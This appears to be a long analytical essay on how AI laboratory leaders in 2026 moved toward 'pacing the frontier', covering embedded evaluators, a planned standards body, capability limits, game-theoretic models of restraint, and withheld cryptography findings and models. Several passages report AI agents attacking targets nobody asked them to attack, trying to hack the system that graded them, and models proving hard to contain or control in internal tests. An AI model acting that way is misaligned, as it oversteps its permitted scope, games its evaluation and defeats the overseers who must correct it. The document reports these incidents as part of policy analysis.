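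No other leader has stated the case for personal ties so plainly. But Amodei's answer left out OpenAI, Meta and Musk's company, which would have continued at full speed whatever he and Hassabis agreed. It also depended on a ban on chip sales, and Minton Beddoes reminded him that the American government wanted to sell the chips.

Anthropic went further in early June. Its co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, according to The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?* The magazine described Clark as calling for a global freeze, but it quoted him and his colleague Marina Favaro as saying, more mildly, that work at Anthropic could undergo "a meaningful slowdown or pause".

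On 17 June, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis attended a closed-door lunch with President Trump and other national leaders at the G7 summit in France. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) also listed the heads of six smaller AI companies among the guests. The official theme was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. Some of the governments present were more worried about losing access to American models than about how fast the models were improving. Days earlier, Anthropic had shut off its two most advanced models for every customer after the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using them.

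At the lunch, Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported them but nothing binding resulted. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) included Altman among those making the call, so his role is uncertain. Amodei and Hassabis, at least, were now working together on policy.

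### Three plans for testing

Between mid-June and mid-July, all three men set out their views on regulation in writing. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found a good deal of common ground. They all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a body that could set standards and limit access to the most dangerous systems, with the United States taking the lead. They disagreed about who should have the last word:

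- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release from its first day.
- Hassabis wanted something like FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal oversight. The AI industry would fund it, and its reviews would be voluntary at first.
- Altman wanted a US-led international forum, on the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries and companies. Those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

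Altman, Clark and even Musk praised Hassabis's proposal of 14 July, so leaders on bad terms were already endorsing one another's ideas two months before September. But these were plans for checking models, and a company whose model passes every check can start training the next one immediately.

The leaders also still disagreed about which models should be public. On 24 July Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, persuaded Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to sign a letter supporting open-weight models. Three days later Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Axios listed both the letter and Amodei's proposals among the summer's manifestos.

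### The summer's alarm

The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July, made the danger much less hypothetical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He thought every company should act as if the incident had been its own.

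Within days, employees of several laboratories published their petition. Altman said on 29 July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Axios described a consensus among American developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic then held back a little, though not for long. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, nine days before the leaders called for a slower pace, and Axios reported major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. By early September Anthropic had paused some of its own training after hacking incidents involving AI agents,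 according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

### 12 September, hour by hour

Berkowitz timed the statements as follows.

| Eastern time | Leader | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei | Published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of about 3,800 words |
| 11 a.m. | Musk | Quoted the essay on X and added "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman | Wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" |
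| 7 p.m. | Hassabis | Wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed work |

Musk's post was the surprise, because he had pointedly stayed out of the industry's own calls for a slowdown in 2026, though he had signed an open letter in 2023 asking laboratories to pause. In an interview recorded the day before the essay appeared, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

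Their posts committed them to very little, since none of the three named a rate, a date or a model that his company would hold back. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that their support for slower development was either an election-season stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

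### What Amodei proposed

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm that they do. When campaigners first called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn far more from current models, and that an extra year or two before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

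His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company lets embedded evaluators in. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei conceded that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support.
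3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Huamani and Chan reported that Amodei ranked possible agreements for the third step by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Common testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

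The second step is in tension with the year or two Amodei hoped to gain. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, since otherwise the Chinese projects would pull ahead. If that lead is only months, American companies cannot gain a year by themselves. They would need China to slow down as well, either by agreement or because it lacked chips and strong American models to learn from. Amodei's position had changed less since Davos than it seemed to that day.

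### How embedded evaluators make promises checkable

An outside tester normally gets a finished model, and can judge how it behaves but not how the company made it or what the company is training next. Embedded evaluators would work inside the company, where they would examine training processes as well as finished models, check whether the company keeps its promises, and report incidents. For instance, if a company had promised to run certain tests before scaling up a training run, they could see whether it ran them first. Amodei gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an example of who might do this work.

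The repeated game from the opening section, with its scores of 3 each for holding back, 2 each for racing and 4 for racing alone, gives an idea of how much this could help. Suppose that evaluators catch a secret breach with probability q in each round, and that the rival then races for good. If δ is again the weight a laboratory gives to the next round, the value V of racing secretly satisfies

V = 4 + δ[q × 2/(1 − δ) + (1 − q)V].

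Holding back is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is at least as much as breaching when δ is at least 1/(1 + q), where δ measures a laboratory's patience and q is the chance that evaluators catch a breach. If evaluators catch every breach, δ must be at least 1/2, and if they catch one in four, it must be at least 0.8. If they never catch any, no laboratory is patient enough to hold back.

But the calculation holds only if the rival learns of the breach. Evaluators inside a company would therefore have to report beyond that company, either to the other laboratories or to a body that all of them trust, without revealing commercial secrets. The company must also have made a promise specific enough for evaluators to check, such as to run a particular test, rather than a vague one to "pace the frontier".

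Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf objected that those supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. Anthropic let its evaluators in voluntarily, and nothing Amodei announced that day would have stopped it from removing them. Evaluators without legal powers could still embarrass a company and give its rivals a reason to stop holding back, which is the threat that deters a laboratory from cheating in the game.

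Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Hassabis made no such promise in their posts.

### The standards body

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been privately discussing a joint standards body since before the essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) noted that the body was modelled on the regulator for brokers, as Hassabis had proposed in July.

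The companies first wanted the government involved, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Officials drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did any more. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. By late September the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

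The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself. The functions 李 described did not include a limit on speed. Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, and critics worried that the body would become a barrier to competitors. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and politicians sometimes create one to be seen responding.

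The working group's list of possible staff included people with personal ties to laboratory leaders. One candidate for scientific adviser was Paul Christiano, who once shared a house with Amodei and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Another was Beth Barnes, who founded METR, so an organisation that Amodei wants inside the laboratories might also help decide who is fit to audit them. The group had not yet approached some of the candidates.

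### The White House Accord

On 29 September AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the name is less alarming than it sounds. The Accord's commitments are voluntary, so it is not in itself illegal for a company to break one.

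The White House added deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Accord therefore reached companies outside the three laboratories' private talks, including Zuckerberg's Meta and Huang's Nvidia. But neither deadline limits how quickly a company can train its next model.

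### From principles to a number

In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still thought it neither feasible nor desirable to stop or pause AI development altogether. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposed shielding companies from lawsuits merely because they complied with the law.

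Anthropic hopes to pull its rivals towards better practices by being both successful and careful, a strategy Amodei calls a "race to the top". He admitted that this strategy has a difficulty, because the company has more influence when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic is therefore leading its rivals in two races, one towards safety practices he considers woefully inadequate and one towards superintelligence.

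On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

A limit needs a unit, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words or pieces of words, where the model gave the i-th one probability pᵢ before seeing it,

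perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is attractive for a treaty because it is a single number that anyone who can run a model on a text can calculate.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its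 models grew more dangerous.

The exchange was unusual because the two companies' leaders openly distrust each other. The companies had stopped arguing about whether anyone should slow down, and one had published data the other could use.

### Why did they agree?

Friendship does not explain the endorsements of 12 September well. Musk and Altman endorsed Amodei's essay that morning, Pacific time, while Hassabis, Amodei's closest ally among the rivals, took nine hours and added a reservation. If personal trust had been decisive, Hassabis should have come first and Altman last. The order may mean little, since Hassabis had given up daily control of his laboratory in August and perhaps needed to clear his words with Google. But Altman, the rival with whom Amodei has the worst relationship, agreed readily and offered to copy Amodei's main proposal.

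Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing common standards in private, so Amodei had some reason to expect that Altman and Hassabis would welcome his essay. But those talks seem to have resulted more from the White House's instruction than from friendship. They also don't easily explain Musk's endorsement, since his company was not one of the three in the reported talks. He had an hour, which was enough time to read the essay but hardly enough to negotiate anything. Personal ties matter more for explaining events earlier in the year, when Amodei and Hassabis discussed a slower pace at Davos and then made a joint proposal at the G7.

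Shared alarm is a stronger explanation. Before the essay, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some work, even though pausing put them at some disadvantage and won little praise, and Pachocki had publicly warned about scaling too fast. But alarm had been high since July, and OpenAI still released Astra. Alarm also doesn't explain why the four leaders spoke on that particular Saturday.

The timing was probably political. The midterm elections were 52 days away, an Anthropic researcher's resignation had drawn enormous attention that week, and members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

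Commercial interest may also explain the endorsements. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares when its chief executive, Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but noted that it had not been enough to delay the share sale. This explanation fits less well for Altman, who did postpone his company's sale, and for Musk, whose company had less of a lead to protect.

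Commercial interest may show more clearly in the kind of limit each company prefers. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some index and a follower 80, and each gains 20 points a year. A speed limit of 10 points a year keeps the follower 20 points behind indefinitely. With a ceiling of 110, the leader has to stop after six months and the follower catches up a year later. Amodei emphasised limits on speed, and OpenAI proposed ceilings that move. If Karpf is right that Anthropic was ahead, each company favoured the design that suited it. They differed only in emphasis, since International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported that Amodei also wanted safety requirements to rise with capability. The two companies would still have to settle this difference before they could sign an agreement.

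Alarm seems to have persuaded the leaders to support slower development, and the politics of the moment favored saying so publicly. People who dislike each other can agree in public that everyone should slow down, because saying so requires no trust. How much a rival should infer from an endorsement depends on whether the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory that plans to race scores 4 if the others hold back and 2 if they don't, so it has good reason to endorse restraint and then race. In the stag hunt, it scores 2 either way and gains nothing by misleading anyone. The endorsements are therefore reassuring only to someone who already believes that the other leaders are frightened.

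### Has anyone slowed down?

The endorsements do not show that AI development slowed, and a slowdown would be hard to detect. Amodei warned that progress "will still seem fast". He was asking companies to improve their models more slowly than they otherwise would, while AI was speeding up its own development.

Suppose that, without any limit, a laboratory's models would gain 10 points on some index this quarter, 15 the next and 22 the one after. If the laboratory holds each gain to 10 points, by the third quarter its models are improving at less than half the speed they could have reached. Outsiders see only steady improvement, so they cannot distinguish this laboratory from one that was never going to accelerate but claims to be showing restraint.

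To tell the two apart, an evaluator would need to see how much computing power the company left idle, which training runs it postponed, and which experiments it decided against. Embedded evaluators might be able to see this. They would also need an agreed way to measure capability, and in early December OpenAI and Anthropic were still arguing about which unit to use.

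## What laboratories have actually withheld

Outsiders can hardly tell whether a laboratory has slowed its training, but they can sometimes see that it has withheld a result or a model. Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they were keeping discoveries about encryption secret. This is the closest parallel in AI to American physicists' decision in 1940 to withhold fission research from publication.

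### Weaknesses in encryption

Much encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For instance, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but if the primes are big enough, recovering them from the product takes too long to be practical. The widely used RSA system relies on this difficulty. Someone who found a fast way to recover the primes could read private messages or forge signatures, and a few pages describing the method might be enough for others to do the same.

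The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, reports that researchers at the two companies found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them separately, while testing unreleased models. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

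The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the government's new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version of RSA that protects most websites and online banking. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google believed they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power.

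The physicists of 1940 could keep Fermi's carbon measurement secret because nobody needed to take precautions against it. Anthropic and OpenAI had to disclose something about their discoveries, because the remedy is for everyone to replace their encryption, and people need a reason to go to that trouble. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The announcement warned defenders, but it also revealed to every other laboratory that such discoveries were possible.

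Disclosing only part of the secret caused other problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. The joint statement was partly meant to calm people.

### Did the companies also stop the research?

Several news organisations reported that the companies kept results secret and also gave up some of the work that might produce more. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*.

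The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Reuters reported that the NSA had also asked Google. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the Reuters account, which said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google had nearly stopped its own in November.

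The companies and the agency have not confirmed this version. The joint statement announced no pause, and in it the companies cited an argument against slowing research. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the laboratories had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Some kind of request still seems likely, because several news organisations reported one, citing people familiar with the matter. It is much less certain that the companies stopped all such work.

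If Reuters has the dates right, Anthropic held back for some weeks before its rivals did. That counts against the claim that no laboratory can stop alone, but a laboratory had unusually little to lose by stopping here. It cannot sell an attack on the world's banking system, and it would endanger itself by publishing one. Anthropic and OpenAI are rushing to replace their own encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory gains most by racing while the others hold back, but if it alone published this discovery, it would gain little besides fame.

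The pause may have lost them some prestige. Laboratories show how good their models are partly by solving famous mathematical problems, and in October OpenAI had published more than 300 results from an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that the release worried some of the world's leading cryptographers, who feared that further advances could undermine encryption. Chen's instruction barred one branch of this work but left OpenAI free to pursue the rest.

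Personal ties do not seem to have caused any of this. The companies made their discoveries separately, and each went to the government. Altman and Amodei did not have to trust each other because each company could deal with the NSA, much as physicists in 1940 dealt with a censorship committee rather than with every rival laboratory. The two companies issued a joint statement despite their leaders' open feud.

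The NSA may want a more permanent role. Constantin (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that the agency is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let it see findings first. The physicists' committee also saw papers before publication, but it had no use of its own for the findings. The NSA breaks codes, so it would have a reason to keep some weaknesses secret for longer than public safety required.

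The government's attitude to China is also less clear than it was in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause AI because China would not. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials supported a pause in cryptography partly because China might steal the work. Fear of China could therefore lead officials to race if they worry more about what China will discover, or to stop if they worry more about theft.

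### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

The argument the companies cited came from Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. She accepts that laboratories should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when defenders need time to respond, but she opposes slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*).

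She reasons that cryptographers usually cannot prove an encryption scheme is secure, so they trust the ones that have survived years of determined attack. If researchers stop attacking schemes, confidence in their security stops growing. She adds that mathematical knowledge will not stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, so a pause by responsible researchers would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

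Suppose, for example, that replacing a vulnerable scheme takes 18 months, and that a hostile government would find the weakness on its own after 24. If an American laboratory finds it after 6 months and raises the alarm, everyone can finish the replacement in time. If the laboratory first pauses for a year, it finds the weakness after 18 months, the replacement takes until month 36, and the hostile government can read people's messages for a year.

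The example assumes that nobody steals the discovery. If spies take it in month 6, the exposure starts at once and lasts 18 months. It also assumes that defenders have not yet been warned, but the NSA has now told everyone to replace the old schemes immediately. Another attack on those schemes would add little to that warning and would give spies one more thing to steal.

Research on the new schemes is different because the world is about to depend on them, so it is much better to find their flaws now. Goldwasser's objection therefore applies much less to a pause limited to the old schemes than to a general pause on cryptography research, which is roughly what the New York Times described. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

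### The attack Anthropic published

Anthropic had already published an attack on a new scheme, HAWK, in July. HAWK was a candidate American standard for post-quantum digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack, which Anthropic's researchers found using a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

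The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Breaking a scheme with a strength of n bits takes about 2ⁿ steps, so going from 128 bits to 64 reduces the work from roughly 3 × 10³⁸ steps, which no computer could finish, to about 2 × 10¹⁹, which a well-funded attacker could manage. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

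Anthropic published this attack but withheld the later findings, and the difference seems to be whether anyone was using the scheme. No working system relied on HAWK, so publication hurt nobody and kept a weak design from becoming a standard. Anthropic published a second attack that day, on a version of the AES cipher with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten, which no working system relied on either. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted the following day, thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at such attacks, because the world was then choosing its new schemes.

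On 30 November Anthropic also published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. The papers describe a theoretical quantum attack, which Goldwasser says would need astronomical resources to threaten any system in use. The company's choices therefore seem to fit a concern for safety better than a general preference for secrecy. Those choices also benefited Anthropic, which got public credit for the discoveries it could safely announce.

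Publication also lets others check the work. Cryptographers can run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. They cannot check the findings the companies withheld, so the public has to rely on the companies and the government to judge how serious those findings are.

### Models for selected customers

Anthropic's best-known case of withholding is Mythos, the model that broke HAWK. According to Axios, Anthropic revealed on 7 April that the unreleased model had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic itself decided to keep Mythos from the public, but the news prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for later models.

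By November Anthropic was withholding much less, keeping some of a model's abilities from most customers and selling them the rest. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

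OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra. It announced that the model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities there, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). There is no public sign that the companies agreed on this approach. OpenAI could copy it without trusting Anthropic and still earn money from Astra's other abilities. The approach works only as well as the safeguards, because the model that the public uses still has the dangerous abilities.

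In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper describing the model. OpenAI published a small version at first, then larger ones in stages, and the full model that November. By August two recent computer science graduates had trained and released their own version, so OpenAI had delayed access to such a model by a few months at most. Critics accused the company of using the danger as publicity. Mythos raises the same suspicion, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling investors how powerful it is.

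### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI stopped some of its own work in the summer of 2026. Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause model training. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also dates it to July, although Axios reported in September that it had happened in August. Altman was already talking about the pause around the end of July, so the August pause over an upcoming model's hacking abilities seems to have been a separate decision.

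OpenAI made this decision alone, after its own accident. Almost any company would stop some work after its product broke into other companies' computers, if only to find out what had gone wrong, so the pause doesn't show that OpenAI would stop for a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. It was training again by late August, and outsiders don't know how much computing power it left idle during the pause.

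Anthropic did not join that pause, and paused some of its own training only after hacking incidents involving its own agents. Amodei later advised laboratories to treat a rival's accident as their own, which neither laboratory had done. If each laboratory stops only after its own accident, its rivals can always use the pause to catch up.

### What Moonshot left out

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot, a Chinese developer outside the American leaders' circle, removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web reported, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. The rest presumably remained because a model that is good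 at programming in general can work out a lot about hacking.

Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights for anyone to use, and did so on 4 November, so removing the material made more sense than restricting access. Removal is not a complete safeguard either, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model on what Moonshot left out. Still, Moonshot accepted a worse score on a test that rivals also use, and nobody has reported that a friend at an American laboratory persuaded it to.

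### The models that nobody outside can use

The laboratories are also holding models much stronger than the ones they sell. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that their company could safely release its strongest models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

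Laboratories may not be holding these models back out of restraint, because they always have a next model that is not ready for customers. Some may be unsafe, and others may be unfinished or too expensive to run. The government is also responsible for some of the delay. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

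Meanwhile, the companies have used unreleased models themselves. Such models found the weaknesses in encryption, and in September OpenAI used one more powerful than Astra to prove a result that mathematicians had sought for decades. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, a smaller concession because it concerns only releases.

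### Secrecy for competitive reasons

Laboratories withhold much that has little to do with danger. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety. Readers of its technical report could not tell how much each reason counted.

Competition seems to have mattered more at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish and could hold "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One person said that it had also blocked a paper about security flaws in ChatGPT because publication might look hostile to OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on such flaws and said that it gave companies a chance to fix them first. If the first account is right, concern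 about relations with a rival stopped DeepMind from publishing a safety problem, although a restraint network is meant to make laboratories act more safely.

One way to tell the motives apart is to ask whom the company told. A laboratory worried about a danger has a reason to alert the people who could reduce it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they reported the weaknesses in encryption, while one protecting a trade secret has no reason to tell anyone. Another is to ask whether secrecy hurt the company. Amodei says that withholding Mythos did, whereas a six-month delay in publishing a useful training method mostly hurts the company's researchers, who wait for credit while their employer keeps its advantage.

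A laboratory can withhold the same work both to protect the public and to stay ahead of competitors, and then these questions do little to show which motive mattered more. Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their methods for finding weaknesses in encryption secret to protect the public, but the same methods might help a competitor build better models for mathematics.

No public account attributes any of these cases to a friendship between rival leaders. Private conversations, particularly between Amodei and Hassabis, could have contributed without being reported, but the known causes are government pressure, a company's own accidents and its judgement of the risk.

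| Case | What they held back, and from whom | Who decided | Did rivals act together? | Personal ties or government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption weaknesses, 2026 | Methods and discovery dates, from the public | Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, in a joint statement after separate discoveries | Government consulted; no known role for ties |
| Cryptography research, autumn 2026 | Reportedly some of the work itself | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Reportedly all paused, at different times | Reported NSA request, which the NSA disputes |
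| Mythos, 2026 | The model at first, later its riskiest abilities, from most customers | Anthropic | No | Neither known |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Strongest hacking abilities, from all but trusted testers | OpenAI | No known agreement | Neither known |
| Training pause, July 2026 | Some training work | OpenAI | No | Neither; its own security incident |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Cyberattack material, from the model's training | Moonshot | No | Neither known |
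| Stronger internal models, 2026 | Whole models, from customers | Each company, and sometimes the US administration | No known agreement | Government in some cases |
| GPT-2, 2019 | The full model, from the public, for nine months | OpenAI | No | Neither known |
| "Strategic" papers, 2025 | Research results, from competitors | Google DeepMind | No | Neither; commercial advantage |

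## Commercial stakes and who controls the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little potential revenue by keeping their findings about encryption secret. Slowing down is commercially riskier, because a company that trains its models more slowly may lose customers, staff and investors to faster competitors. For that reason, a leader who sincerely fears AI can still decide to race.

Amodei is the clearest example. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells in its prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares. The company sold shares to the public a few weeks later.

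A cynic would behave this way, and so would someone who wanted every laboratory to slow down but expected the others to refuse. Amodei may also believe that the world is safer if Anthropic wins the race. Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that the laboratories race largely because their leaders fear one another, and that each leader thinks he is the one who would handle the technology safely. That belief gives a leader a moral reason to win as well as a financial one.

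### How quickly must a breach come to light?

Suppose in each period a laboratory scores T = 5 if it races while its rival holds back, R = 3 if both hold back, P = 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section with different scores. As before, the two laboratories agree to hold back, and if one catches the other racing, it races in every later period.

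A laboratory that races in secret for k periods scores T in each of them and P in every period afterwards. If δ is the weight it gives to the next period, cheating is worth

T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + Pδᵏ/(1 − δ),

and keeping the agreement is worth R/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

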